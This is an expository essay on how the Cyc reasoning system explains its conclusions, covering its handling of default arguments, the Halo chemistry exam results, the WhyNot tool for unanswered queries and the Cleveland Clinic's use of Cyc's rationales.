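Under the general test in Cycorp's 1998 manual, Cyc accepts a statement if there is at least one argument for it and, for every argument against it, a preferred argument in favour. "Fred mainly speaks Basque" passes because the argument about Vitoria is preferred to both of the others. "Fred mainly speaks Spanish" fails because the argument about Vitoria is preferred to the only argument for it. If strong arguments on each side are equally hard to dismiss, Cyc accepts neither the statement nor its negation.

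Someone who expected Fred to speak Spanish needs to know why the argument for Spanish was rejected. A list of the supports for "Basque" would not explain this, because it would omit both that argument and the preference for specific rules.

The premise about Vitoria is hypothetical, and it is false because most people in the real city speak Spanish at home. A resident could not tell from the answer alone that the premise is false, since some people in Vitoria do mainly speak Basque. If the explanation included the premise, the resident would see the mistake immediately.

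### The reliability of a long argument

A long argument may depend on many default rules, and even if each rule holds 99% of the time, they may not all hold together. If *n* steps are independent and each holds with probability *r*, the probability that they all hold is *rⁿ*. For 100 steps at 99%, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Number of steps | Each step 99% reliable | Each step 99.9% reliable |
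|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Hundred-step arguments are common in Cyc, and Cycorp's overview mentions chains of a thousand steps or more. The length of these arguments doesn't mean that most of their conclusions are wrong, because many steps are matters of category or definition and have no exceptions. A conclusion can also be true even if one step towards it fails. For example, a parent who does not love the child might smile for another reason.

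The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because several may use the same rule or fail in the same unusual circumstances. If each of 100 steps has a 99% probability of holding, the probability that they all hold could be anywhere from 0 to 99%, depending on how their exceptions overlap.

Cyc marks a conclusion as default true whether it depends on one default rule or a hundred, so its truth values do not reflect the length of the argument. In MYCIN, by contrast, a conclusion usually became weaker with each uncertain rule in the chain. Cyc, as described in the 1998 manual, lets people attach probabilities to assertions but does not require any particular method for combining them.

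Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors, and mention that people often prefer short arguments to long ones. Since each assertion in a Cyc argument has its own truth value, an explanation could at least show the user how many of its premises are true only by default.

### When specialised code does the work

The first-step example resembles the work of a general theorem prover, a program that can in principle reason from any set of statements in its language. Cyc had one but called it only as a last resort. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat says the team switched the prover off about a decade earlier because more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

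Cyc continued to apply rules, and Cycorp (2021) still described its engine as working through transformations and removals. But much of its speed comes from specialised reasoners, or HL modules. "HL" stands for heuristic level, the form in which Cyc stores and processes knowledge efficiently, as opposed to the CycL that people read. Cyc had 20 specialised reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. For each problem, Cyc uses the most efficient reasoner that can make progress, then repeats the process with whatever remains.

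One of these reasoners handles relations that pass along a chain, such as physical location. To prove that Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might follow dozens of links from one place to the next larger one. The specialised reasoner stores the result of every such chain in advance, so it needs only one lookup. Similarly, Cyc can replace the chain of about a dozen links from "dog" to "partially tangible thing", which passes through "mammal" and "animal", with a single step. Other reasoners solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations.

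When Cyc got the right answers too slowly, the team showed the trace of its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided such cumbersome work. The experts' shortcut often became a new reasoner. Cyc could then answer faster, but its reasoning no longer included the detailed steps the experts had seen.

This complicates Lenat and Marcus's claim that Cyc produces a "complete, auditable, step-by-step trace" of every argument. They print the first-step example but no trace from an actual run, so Cycorp's documentation is the best evidence of what a trace contains. *HL support* describes HL supports as a way to package justifications that are "either impractical or impossible to manifest". One HL support can represent thousands or even millions of justifications. Some supports are guaranteed to lead back to assertions, while others represent reasoning that exists only in code.

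A stored chain such as the one from "dog" to "partially tangible thing" probably belongs to the first group. Cyc can show a user the dozen links, each an assertion that somebody can check. But Cyc answered by looking up a stored result, not by following those links, so the longer explanation is a reconstruction, much like Rex's story about the dam. Normally this makes no difference, because the stored result came from the same links. But if an engineer had deleted a link and the stored result had not been updated, Cyc could still return a conclusion that the links no longer supported. Only a record of the lookup would show how Cyc had reached that wrong answer.

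A reasoner that balances chemical equations may have no logical steps to show. A trace could include every fact and rule that Cyc used and still leave out how the reasoner's code found the answer, because the code is neither a fact nor a rule. An auditor can sometimes check the result without knowing the method. If the code returns 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O, for example, the auditor can count four hydrogen atoms and two oxygen atoms on each side. If there is no such check, the auditor has to read the code or test it on problems with known answers.

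Some of Cyc's conclusions depend on the absence of an assertion. Its builders entered the biological classification of living things and a single rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. This spared them from entering millions of separate rules, such as that no moose is a mouse or that no dog is a cat. Cyc can use the rule and the classification to conclude that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals. A trace can cite both, but the absence of a link between moose and mice is not an assertion, so it has no author or date. To check that part of the argument, an auditor would have to search the classification again and make sure that nobody had left out a link.

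## Cyc's explanations graded in a chemistry exam

Users have to learn CycL to check Cyc's reasons in their original form. Few end users will do that, so Cyc can also print its assertions, rules and questions in English. Its engineers attach a template to each predicate (a CycL term that names a relation), and Cyc combines the templates automatically.

Panton and colleagues print the template for `hasDiet`, which relates a kind of animal to what it eats. Given the assertion `(hasDiet Termite Wood)`, Cyc uses the template as follows:

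1. It looks up the first term, `Termite`, in its English lexicon and makes a noun phrase, "termites".
2. It adds the adverb "typically".
3. It chooses the form of the verb "eat" that agrees with the subject.
4. It makes a second noun phrase, "wood", from the other term.
5. It joins the parts into the sentence "Termites typically eat wood."

Cyc's templates contain grammatical instructions, so they can produce different verb tenses and make verbs agree with their subjects, whereas MYCIN's were mostly fixed words with gaps. In 2006 the lexicon behind Cyc's templates covered more than 20,000 forms of single words, 40,000 phrases and 100,000 proper names. Cyc can express a new assertion without anyone writing a sentence for it if the assertion's predicate has a template and its terms have English names.

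The word "typically" comes from the template, not from the assertion's truth value. A reader can learn from it that statements about diet are generalisations, but not whether Cyc treats this one as true by default or without exception.

Depending on the application, Cyc paraphrases either tersely, which may be ambiguous, or more precisely, which can be wordy and stilted. For example, the lexicon links the word "tree" to the term `Tree-ThePlant`. A terse paraphrase could use just "tree", which might also mean a kind of diagram, while a precise one would have to rule out that meaning. The extra words do little harm in one sentence, but they add up in an argument of a hundred steps.

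### The Halo pilot

Three chemistry professors graded explanations in this generated English for the Halo pilot, Vulcan's test of knowledge-based systems. Vulcan, Paul Allen's company, hoped eventually to build a "Digital Aristotle" that would tutor students and help scientists with research. Three teams took part, one from Cycorp, one from the German company Ontoprise, and one from the research institute SRI International, which worked with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) dates the start of the pilot to 2002, and Vulcan and the teams published their joint results in 2004.

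Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. The pages covered the quantities of substances in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. Vulcan chose this material partly because it did not require diagrams or reasoning about uncertainty. The exam was therefore a poor test of how well Cyc could explain a choice between conflicting default arguments, such as those about Fred's language.

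The teams had 50 sample questions. Once they finished their systems, Vulcan locked the systems away and released 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high school students take to earn college credit. The teams then had two weeks to translate the questions into their own formal languages. A committee checked that the translations did not add or omit information.

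*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) describes the exam from the SRI team's side. It had 50 multiple-choice questions, 25 that needed detailed answers and 25 that were free-form. Many of the detailed-answer and free-form questions had several parts, so there were 168 gradable parts in total. Vulcan intended the free-form questions to push the systems beyond their abilities.

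The professors graded separately, giving each part 0, 0.5 or 1 for the correctness of the answer and a second mark on the same scale for the explanation. Unlike students, the systems had to explain even their multiple-choice answers. According to *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* (Knowledge Systems Group, UT-Austin, 2004), an explanation had to be correct, coherent, logical and succinct to earn full marks.

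### Three ways to explain an answer

All three systems kept a record of the rules they used, but the teams turned it into English in different ways.

SRI's engineers wrote the English text of the explanations themselves. They knew from earlier expert systems that users would not understand a complete record of the reasoning, which included steps such as matching variables and converting units. So for each rule worth explaining, an engineer wrote an opening and a closing sentence, and listed any facts that needed their own explanation between the two.

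Barker and colleagues give an example explanation of the concentration of ions in a sodium hydroxide solution. It begins by stating that the concentration is at its maximum if the dissolved substance is a strong electrolyte, meaning that it splits completely into ions. It then shows that sodium hydroxide is a strong base and therefore a strong electrolyte, and ends with the concentration, 1.00 molar. Adding explanations like this to the knowledge base took about three of the team's 28 person-months.

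Ontoprise ran its inference engine twice. Angele, Moench and colleagues (2003), in *Ontology-Based Query and Answering in Chemistry*, describe how the first run answered the question and logged each rule that had succeeded, along with its values. The second run applied a separate set of explanation rules to this log. In one of their examples, the system has to find the dissociation constant of an acid, Ka, which measures the acid's strength. The solution has a concentration of 0.2 molar and a pH of 3. The explanation contains two calculations, given here in the order a chemist would do them:

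1. pH = −log[H⁺], so the concentration of hydrogen ions, [H⁺], is 0.001.
2. Ka = [H⁺][A⁻]/[HA]. The acid releases equal amounts of H⁺ and A⁻, so Ka = 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.000005.

The log listed Ka as 0.00000499, and the explanation rule rounded it. Ontoprise's engineers wrote explanation rules only for steps that mattered to a human reader, and not for technical steps such as converting data between formats. Most of the steps they explained corresponded to laws in the textbook. By the end, the system had 345 rules for answering questions and 138 for explaining the answers.

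In the second run, explanation rules could in principle do more than fill in templates. If the system found one substance more acidic than another both from their pH values and from the number of oxygen atoms in their formulas, a rule could choose one argument and omit the other. Ontoprise ran short of time and made little use of this ability.

Cyc could already put every step of a proof into English, so Cycorp did not need to write text for individual chemistry rules. The team spent much of its effort on filters that removed steps from the proof before Cyc printed it.

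SRI and Ontoprise therefore left a step out of an explanation unless somebody had written text for it, while Cycorp included every step that a filter did not remove. An oversight by the engineers could leave a necessary step out of an SRI or Ontoprise explanation, or an unnecessary one in a Cyc explanation. Ontoprise lost explanation marks on one correct answer because a typing error had disabled the relevant explanation rule, and on another question because nobody had written the rule. Cyc produced an explanation for every question it answered correctly.

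### The scores

Barker and colleagues give the overall scores, averaged across the three professors. The last column divides each team's explanation score by its correctness score.

| Team | Correctness | Explanation | Explanation ÷ correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | 0.73 |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | 0.73 |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | 0.65 |

SRI's correctness score corresponds to a 3 on the AP exam's five-point scale, which is enough for course credit at some universities. The comparison is approximate because the pilot covered only part of the chemistry syllabus and did not deduct marks for wrong answers.

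On the multiple-choice questions, SRI and Ontoprise scored about 70% for correctness and Cycorp slightly above 50%. Some of this difference came from Cyc's method. It first tried to find the right option and, if that failed, tried to prove other options wrong. Sometimes this left more than one option, and an answer with several letters received no credit. The other teams' engineers chose the approach to each question in advance. Cycorp did slightly better than the other teams on the detailed questions, where this problem did not arise, and SRI was clearly ahead on the free-form ones. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the others', but Cycorp could not show that the size helped.

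SRI's explanations scored 51% on the multiple-choice questions, 34% on the detailed ones and 22% on the free-form ones. The published results show Cycorp's and Ontoprise's explanation scores by section only as charts.

A system that could not answer a question had nothing to explain, so it lost marks for both the answer and the explanation. The professors also rarely gave marks for explaining a wrong answer, even if the explanation was good. The explanation scores therefore partly measure how much chemistry each system got right.

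Comparing the explanation scores directly, 24% for Cycorp and 36% for SRI, exaggerates how much worse Cycorp's explanations were, because Cycorp also scored lower on correctness (37% against 49%). If Cycorp's explanation score had been in the same proportion to its correctness score as SRI's, it would have been 37 × 36/49, or about 27%. Roughly nine of the 12 percentage points between the explanation scores therefore reflect the difference in correct answers, and only three reflect lower marks for explaining them. This estimate is crude, because the systems answered different questions correctly and some answers are easier to explain than others.

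The marking scale may have had the opposite effect. An explanation could score only 0, 0.5 or 1, so a very long one and a slightly long one might both have received half a mark.

### "Once again buried"

All three professors considered SRI's explanations the best and found Cycorp's generated English the hardest to understand. Some of Cycorp's explanations were more than 16 pages long. One professor, commenting on the systems' output, wrote that no question on the exam needed more than half a page of reasoning.

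The professors rarely found errors in Cycorp's explanations, but typical comments were that the calculations were "correct but once again buried" and that the text was "not well focused". The problem was especially bad for questions with a lot of arithmetic, because Cyc explained each operation separately. A chemist would write the calculation of Ka above in one line, but a full proof also has to justify the multiplication and the division, and these steps take as much space as the law of chemistry that the question is about.

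The other systems had similar faults to a lesser degree. Barker and colleagues report that the most common problem with SRI's explanations was the wrong level of detail, usually too much. The system repeated passages with small variations when the professors expected one general statement. Occasionally there was too little detail. For example, if the knowledge base already contained the value of an equilibrium constant, the explanation stated it without deriving it.

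Some of the professors' comments were about exam conventions. They expected a student to set up the problem, substitute the numbers and then solve it, and to round the result to a suitable number of digits. One professor complained that a system's explanations often started from the answer instead of leading to it. Backward chaining works in this order, so a system that prints its steps in the order it took them will have this fault even if every step is clear.

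### What the exam could measure

The systems submitted their explanations as printed text, so they could not show a short answer first and reveal more on request. The Knowledge Systems Group at UT-Austin attributes some of the marks lost for verbose or redundant explanations to this lack of drill-down. The restriction probably hurt Cycorp most, since Cyc could explain even minor details if a reader asked. Even with drill-down, Cyc would still have had to choose which steps to show first, and its filters were bad at picking out the important ones.

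The professors also had no agreed scale for marking these explanations. AP guidelines cover what students write, and students do not repeat long passages word for word. The professors made no attempt to coordinate their standards, and their explanation marks varied more than their correctness marks. Even for SRI, whose explanation marks were the most consistent, the professor who gave the fewest marks for correctness gave the most for explanation:

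| Professor | SRI's correctness marks (of 168) | SRI's explanation marks (of 168) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.5 | 57 |
| Second | 81 | 58 |
| Third | 77 | 68 |

All three still ranked the systems in the same overall order. The ranking is therefore better supported than the exact percentages.

The way a team translated a question could also change the explanation. Angele and colleagues tried two translations of a question about the pH of a hydrochloric acid solution. The system correctly answered that the pH was 0 both times, but justified the answer differently. With one translation, it calculated the pH from the concentration of hydrogen ions and explained that the acid splits completely. With the other, it used a formula for the pH of an acid and referred the reader to a table in the textbook. In the exam, the professors saw only the explanation from the translation the team chose.

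SRI's explanations may have been better because of its templates, the chemists who helped it, or both. Four chemists condensed the 70 textbook pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws for SRI, and reviewed its system's output for correctness and clarity. Cycorp and Ontoprise relied on knowledge engineers who had to learn the chemistry themselves.

The professors were also marking an exam, not trying to learn from the explanations or decide whether to trust an answer. They could recognise a good explanation, but the pilot did not test whether a student would understand it or whether a reader would notice a mistake. The professors found few errors in Cycorp's explanations, which is encouraging, but this is weaker evidence for a 16-page text than for a short one, because an examiner is less likely to check every line.

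### Too many steps, weak filters or clumsy English?

Cycorp's explanations may have been hard to read because the proofs contained too many steps, the filters removed too few of them, or the English for each step was poor. Engineers could address the first problem by changing how Cyc reasons, the second by changing how it selects steps to print, and the third by changing how it words them.

To fit a 16-page explanation on half a page, Cyc would have had to leave out or combine most of the steps. Better wording alone could not have made the explanation 32 times shorter, because a 20-word sentence would have had to shrink to less than one word.

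The wording may still have made the explanations harder to follow. Vulcan and the teams acknowledged that Cyc's English was clumsy because Cyc assembled it automatically instead of using sentences written for the project. But the complaints Cycorp quoted were about length and focus, not grammar or vocabulary. The professors judged the generated English the least comprehensible, but they were reacting to the wording and the length together, so their judgement does not show whether the wording itself was a problem.

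There is some evidence that the proofs themselves were too long. A system that answers a multiple-choice question by ruling out four wrong options needs four arguments, where a direct proof needs one. A filter can shorten those arguments, but it can't turn them into a direct proof. The professors complained about proofs of this kind, although one professor praised a "good use of selective elimination".

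It is less clear that Cyc's proofs were longer than the other systems'. Vulcan and the teams did not publish a comparison of proof lengths, and the other two systems' records also contained technical steps that readers never saw. Cyc took over 12 hours on the exam, compared with about five for SRI and at most two for Ontoprise, but this is weak evidence of longer proofs, because some of the extra time came from the size of Cyc's knowledge base and its server crashed during the run.

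The evidence is strongest for weak filtering. A comment that the right calculation is "buried" means that the explanation contains what the reader needs, along with too much else. Cycorp accepted this diagnosis. It said that its filters needed significant work and reported substantial progress on them in later projects. But the pilot did not test the diagnosis directly. One could test it by preparing several versions of the explanation for a single proof, some with fewer steps and some with the same steps in better English, and having the same chemists mark them all.

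### Cycorp's reply and the case against printing proofs

Cycorp argued that its low explanation scores were not due to errors or missing explanations. It said that the explanations contained the important principles of chemistry but surrounded them with trivial reasoning, and that the professors seemed to value conciseness more than correctness or completeness. The professors' comments support Cycorp's description of the explanations. Its point about conciseness is a weaker defence, because Vulcan's guidelines asked for explanations that were clear, concise and suitable for an AP exam. Cycorp also did not address the questions Cyc got wrong, which probably lowered its explanation scores more than verbosity did.

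Cycorp's method had an advantage that earned no credit in the exam. Cyc generated its English from the formal steps of the proof, so the explanation would normally show a faulty rule as Cyc had used it. SRI's explanations were less closely tied to the system's reasoning. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation could contain different facts from those the system had used to reach its answer, and that the software did not check whether the English matched the formal rule. The engineer had to make sure that they matched, and also had to write many rules twice, once formally and once in English.

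Ontoprise's text was also written by hand, so it could hide faults in the knowledge base. On multiple-choice question 11, Angele and colleagues found slight bugs in parts of it, but the explanation "fit pretty well". A professor who read only the explanation might have had no reason to suspect a fault.

Vulcan and the three teams judged that building explanations directly from a system's proof strategy was "neither straightforward nor particularly successful", especially if the system's designers had not planned for explanation. Davis had said much the same about MYCIN. Vulcan and the teams also thought that correct answers were of little use if people could not understand them.

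They suggested two alternatives. One was to represent problem-solving methods explicitly, as Clancey had done with diagnostic strategy, so that an explanation could describe the method as well as the facts and rules. The other was to reason further about the finished proof to produce a more readable version, as Ontoprise had begun to do with its second run.

A question that defeated all three systems illustrates the need for explicit methods. It asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and for a possible explanation if the result was unreasonable. Phenol has a Ka of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the concentration was 10⁻⁵ molar. The usual shortcut for a weak acid goes as follows:

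1. [H⁺] ≈ √(Ka × concentration) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸.
2. pH = −log(3.6 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 7.4.

A pH above 7 is alkaline, so this result cannot be right for an acid. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that water produces, and in such a dilute solution these outnumber the ones from the phenol. A system could print both lines of the calculation and still be unable to explain the error. It would also need to know what the shortcut assumes and when that assumption fails, which the calculation does not include.

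Vulcan and the teams estimated that each team had spent about $10,000 per textbook page, or $700,000 for the whole syllabus. They rated SRI's explanations highest but doubted that the method would scale easily, since engineers had to write text for each important rule. They thought Cycorp's approach might eventually scale better. One template for `hasDiet` works for every animal in the knowledge base, whereas writing explanations by hand for millions of assertions would be impractical. Cycorp could therefore keep its generated English, but it needed a better way to decide which steps to print.

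## How Cyc's explanations were shortened and made interactive

By 2005 Cycorp had an explanation system that partly answered the Halo professors' complaints. Cyc recorded in memory the facts, rules and calculations behind each successful proof, then reasoned about the finished proof to work out how best to present it, much as Vulcan and the three teams had suggested. Users read the answer and the chain of reasoning in English, and could trace a step to its outside source where possible. Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues (2010), in *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers’ Ad Hoc Queries*, credit David Baxter and four colleagues with this way of turning Cyc's proofs into English arguments.

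With drill-down, John might at first see only that he qualifies because he is unemployed and has paid contributions. If he asked about "unemployed", he would see the two facts that support it. Asking about those facts would show him which clerk entered them on 3 March.

Cyc still had to select what to include in its first answer. It could leave out whatever the reader already knew, but in 2010 Lenat and colleagues still listed this as future work. They wanted to remove "as much prior and tacit knowledge as possible" from Cyc's justifications, and expected this to be the easiest part of shortening its answers.

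The rule is risky because it relies on assumptions about what the reader knows. In the example of Fred in Vitoria, the false premise was that most residents mainly speak Basque at home. A system writing for a resident would probably treat this as common knowledge and cut it. The resident could still ask to see the premise, but would have no particular reason to.

### Guessed premises

The 2005 system could also present arguments with gaps. Cyc used deduction first. If that failed, it used abduction, which here means filling the gaps with plausible guesses to reach a provisional answer. The user could then confirm or deny the guesses from within the explanation.

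Suppose nobody had recorded whether John is available for work. Cyc could provisionally answer that he is eligible, marking his availability as a guess, and a benefits officer could immediately confirm or reject it. MYCIN would have prompted the user for this fact in the middle of its search. Cyc shows the guess within the argument that depends on it, so the officer has less need to ask why it matters. However, a confirmed guess is only as reliable as the person who confirms it, and John has a reason to say he is available even if he isn't.

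Data can sometimes confirm an explanation. Lenat and Marcus describe a project that Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, carried out for the National Library of Medicine. The project started with databases of patients' genomes and the diseases that had brought them to hospital. Statistical methods found correlations between mutations and diseases, but the results were extremely noisy. For each correlation, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could account for it. In one example, a mutation lies next to a gene whose protein could speed up a certain reaction, and ten steps later the effect on the patient's bones explains early osteoporosis.

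Such a chain generally predicted other things about the patient, like slightly raised vitamin D, that could be checked against the patient database. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc was far faster at explaining a given correlation than at proposing causal chains unprompted. They do not say how many of its chains passed the check.

### Questions that get no answer

A guess can fill the gap in an argument that is nearly complete, but many questions go unanswered. A textbook section on explanation, *5.4 Knowledge Representation Issues*, lists "whynot" as a third kind of question alongside MYCIN's "how" and "why". MYCIN could often answer a "whynot" question by pointing to a single rule that had failed. A knowledge base the size of Cyc's may contain many routes to a conclusion, and an accurate explanation of the failure would be that none of them worked.

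Cyc's builders assume that its knowledge is incomplete, so if Cyc can't prove a statement true or false, it returns "unknown". Chalupsky and Russ (2002), in *WhyNot*, sort the possible causes into four groups:

- The knowledge base lacks a fact or rule.
- The inference engine ran out of time, or cannot make the inference at all.
- The user asked something other than what they meant, or used a term the knowledge base doesn't contain.
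- The knowledge base or the software has a bug.

A system can detect and report a timeout or an undefined term, but most other failures are silent. An engineer can read the record of the failed search, but Chalupsky and Russ found this difficult and slow for specialists and often impossible for anyone else.

Their tool, also called WhyNot, still looks for a partial proof, one in which some premises are not known to be true but are plausible. The user can then examine each missing premise and decide whether it belongs in the knowledge base.

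### Does Fred speak German?

Chalupsky and Russ demonstrate the tool on a small knowledge base about another Fred. It states that Fred, Phil and Susi are people, that Phil is Fred's parent, and that German is the national language of Germany, with similar facts about the United States, France and Canada. There are four rules:

1. People speak the national language of the country they are citizens of.
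2. A person's native language is the national language of the country they were born in.
3. People speak their native language.
4. People speak the native language of their parents.

Someone asks whether Fred speaks German, and the system returns "unknown". WhyNot finds these partial proofs:

| Route | Missing facts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fred speaks the native language of his parent Phil | Phil was born in Germany | 0.708 |
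| Fred speaks the language of the country he is a citizen of | Fred is a citizen of Germany | 0.556 |
| Fred speaks the native language of his parent Susi | Susi is Fred's parent; Susi was born in Germany | 0.208 |

By default, WhyNot hides anything that scores below 0.3, so the user sees only the first two. It also rejects a proof in which Fred is his own parent, because the knowledge base rules that out.

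WhyNot scores a premise 1 if it is true, 0 if unknown and −1 if false. When a rule has several conditions, WhyNot takes a weighted average of their scores, but a single false condition makes the whole rule fail. Conditions such as "Fred is a person" get less weight because they are usually true and give the user little information. Conclusions deeper in the proof also count for less, on the grounds that a longer chain is more likely to be wrong.

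The printed scores fit a weight of 0.25 for "is a person" and a reduction of a quarter for the second rule in a chain. These two values come from working backwards, but they reproduce all three results:

- **Citizenship.** Fred is a person (1, with weight 0.25), his citizenship is unknown (0), and German is Germany's language (1). The average is 1.25 / 2.25 = 0.556.
- **Phil.** The rule about birthplace has the same pattern, so it also gives 0.556. It is the second rule in the chain, so this falls to 0.417. Averaging it with the known fact that Phil is Fred's parent gives (1 + 0.417) / 2 = 0.708.
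- **Susi.** Nobody has recorded that Susi is Fred's parent, so the average is (0 + 0.417) / 2 = 0.208.

The score therefore measures how much of a proof is already in the knowledge base, not how likely the missing part is. Phil's birthplace outranks Fred's citizenship only because the route through Phil uses one more known fact. Chalupsky and Russ say any such scoring will be imperfect, and they show several proofs so the user can choose.

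The printed list also omits a proof that the rules allow. If Fred himself was born in Germany, then German is his native language (rule 2) and he speaks it (rule 3). This proof lacks only one fact and would score about 0.53 by the same arithmetic. Chalupsky and Russ do not comment on the omission. Many people would first guess that Fred was born in Germany, so a user who relied on the list might add the wrong fact or give up.

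When asked whether Fred speaks French, WhyNot finds two equally good proofs, one using France and the other Canada. It merges them and reports that the answer would follow if Phil had been born in a country whose national language is French, such as France or Canada.

### WhyNot on Cyc

The first working version ran on a copy of Cyc with over 1,000,000 facts and 35,000 rules. It was part of a programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, to let subject experts such as microbiologists build knowledge bases with little or no help from knowledge engineers. If an expert's question came back as "unknown", the expert could request an analysis and do other work while it ran.

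Partial proofs take a lot of computation to find. In an ordinary search, the engine can abandon a rule as soon as one condition fails. WhyNot has to check the remaining conditions, since the one that failed may be the missing fact. Some of Cyc's relations, such as the one for an object's location, have hundreds of rules. At first WhyNot ran out of time before trying them all, so Chalupsky and Russ gave each rule an equal share of the time available. One explanation took about 30 seconds the first time and under five seconds after that.

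WhyNot omits steps that only join statements with "and", along with steps that only its inference engine needs. Both kinds are safe to omit because they have nothing to do with the subject. Cyc's own templates put the remaining steps into English. These omissions would probably not have helped much in the Halo exam, where the professors complained about arithmetic steps.

Cyc was asked, "Can Anthrax lethally infect animals?" Its knowledge base contained the fact that anthrax can lethally infect mammals and a rule that extends such facts to narrower types, so it could have concluded that anthrax can lethally infect sheep. But "animal" is broader than "mammal", so the rule did not apply, and WhyNot reported that the premise "animals are a type of mammal" was unknown.

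The partial proof leads the expert to the right part of the knowledge base, but filling the gap with the missing statement, that all animals are mammals, would badly damage it, because Cyc could then conclude that birds and fish are mammals too. The fault was that the question was too general. Chalupsky and Russ point out that Cyc already had mammals as a type of animal, which makes the reverse unlikely, but they had found no reliable way for the tool to use such clues. A microbiologist would spot this mistake at once, but might add a subtler one to the knowledge base in a field where they were less sure.

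WhyNot's explanations were also reconstructions. The tool had its own inference engine, PowerLoom, which fetched facts and rules from Cyc as it needed them. A partial proof therefore showed what would have answered the question rather than what Cyc tried. If Cyc had every fact it needed but ran out of time, WhyNot might find a complete proof, and the user would learn that nothing was missing.

DARPA's programme included repeated evaluations of the experts' tools, and Chalupsky and Russ expected these to show how useful WhyNot was. Their paper came out before the evaluations were complete, and it gives running times but no figures for how often an expert found the real fault.

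### Rationales at the Cleveland Clinic

Heart researchers at the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc's explanations in their daily work. A researcher might ask whether surgeons had ever inserted a certain type of aortic valve in reverse to replace a mitral valve, and how often an infection followed. Previously, the researcher would explain the question to a medically trained intermediary, who passed it to a database specialist. The results came back the same way, often after several rounds of clarification.

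With the new system, the Semantic Research Assistant, the researcher typed the question in English. Cyc could not reliably parse such long questions, so it listed phrases with blanks, and the researcher picked the ones that matched the question. Cyc combined these into a formal query and sent it to the hospital's databases.

Users could click on an answer to see its rationale. One query was about pericardial aortic valves, but the database recorded the device only as a "Model9000IDE". The rationale linked the two by stating that every 9000IDE is a pericardial aortic valve and that implanting an aortic valve counts as replacing the patient's own. Rationales could trace an answer back to patient records, notes from the operation, experts' rules, or medical facts with their sources.

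Researchers most need to see these steps because somebody had to decide how the hospital's data relates to medical terms. In another example, the database contains only the diameter of the left atrium, one of the heart's chambers, and Cyc's rules count the atrium as enlarged above 4.2 cm in men and 3.8 cm in women. A researcher who used different thresholds would get the wrong group of patients, and would see this in the rationale.

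Before the system, researchers in these fields asked about 300 new questions a year, and most took one to ten weeks to answer to their satisfaction. By 2010, most took 5 to 50 minutes. That is about 2,000 times faster, although the weeks were mostly spent waiting for other people. The system ran over 2,000 queries a week, but many were repeats. Two fixed sets, of 275 and 256 queries, produced the data the hospital reports to outside medical bodies.

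None of this depends on the rationales, since the answers would have arrived just as quickly if nobody had opened one. Lenat and colleagues write that the rationales encourage users to trust the answers, but more trust is an improvement only if the answers are correct. They report no test of whether researchers understood the rationales, or whether anyone used one to spot a patient who had been wrongly included.

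Before running a query, Cyc printed it in English so that the researcher could check it. Lenat and colleagues found that users had trouble keeping track of conditions about time when they were written as sentences, so the team added a timeline. In "patients with x less than 30 days after y in 2009", for instance, either event could be the one in 2009, and drawing both versions makes the difference obvious. This kind of mistake would not show up in a rationale, which explains why a patient fits the formal query, because every step can be correct even if that query is not what the researcher meant.

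The team found that the way answers were presented was one of the biggest influences on whether physicians used the system themselves, though they had expected it to be minor. To shorten the justifications, they planned to give Cyc an explicit model of each user, covering what the person knows, which details they like to see, what they have asked recently and why they are asking. Engineers would gather the rules for this by interviewing people after they had used the system.

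Work with the hospital continued through Lucid, a new company bringing Cyc to market. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes a system meant to find suitable patients for clinical studies and give a clear chain of reasoning for each choice. The 2010 version had much the same aim.

### The 2023 standard and "somewhat stilted" English

Lenat and Marcus list 16 requirements for a trustworthy AI. The first is that it give concise explanations that stand up to repeated questions, and that it allow for constraints on the user, such as a lack of time. They acknowledge that people seldom hold one another to this standard, but say it is normal in science and in major decisions about a family's health or money.

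They also say that a system can seem condescending or pedantic when it explains too much, and cryptic when it explains too little, in which case, more seriously, people misunderstand it. To avoid both problems, the system has to keep an up-to-date model of each person it deals with, which is close to what the Cleveland team had planned 13 years earlier.

Lenat and Marcus show Cyc meeting only part of this standard. Templates turn each statement into "passable" English, and further rules join the steps of an argument into a "somewhat stilted but readable" paragraph. Lenat and Marcus do not show Cyc explaining the same answer to two different readers, and they report no test with users. The stilted English may be the smaller problem, since the Halo professors complained mainly about length and focus.

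Lenat and Marcus suggest that large language models could improve the wording of Cyc's explanations. Human editors might use a model's alternative phrasings to improve Cyc's templates, or the model might eventually replace the templates. Checking the new wording by translating it back into CycL would require a reliable translation. Cycorp's team tried translating into CycL with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, using a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain date. The result looked nearly right, but it had the date touching the object. Later models may do much better, but errors like this would make good explanations appear wrong.

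### Cyc today and its critics

On its website, Cycorp calls itself the world's leading provider of "Machine Reasoning AI" and offers Cyc for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains. It presents step-by-step logical reasoning as the purpose of the project, but cites no tests of how well customers follow the steps.

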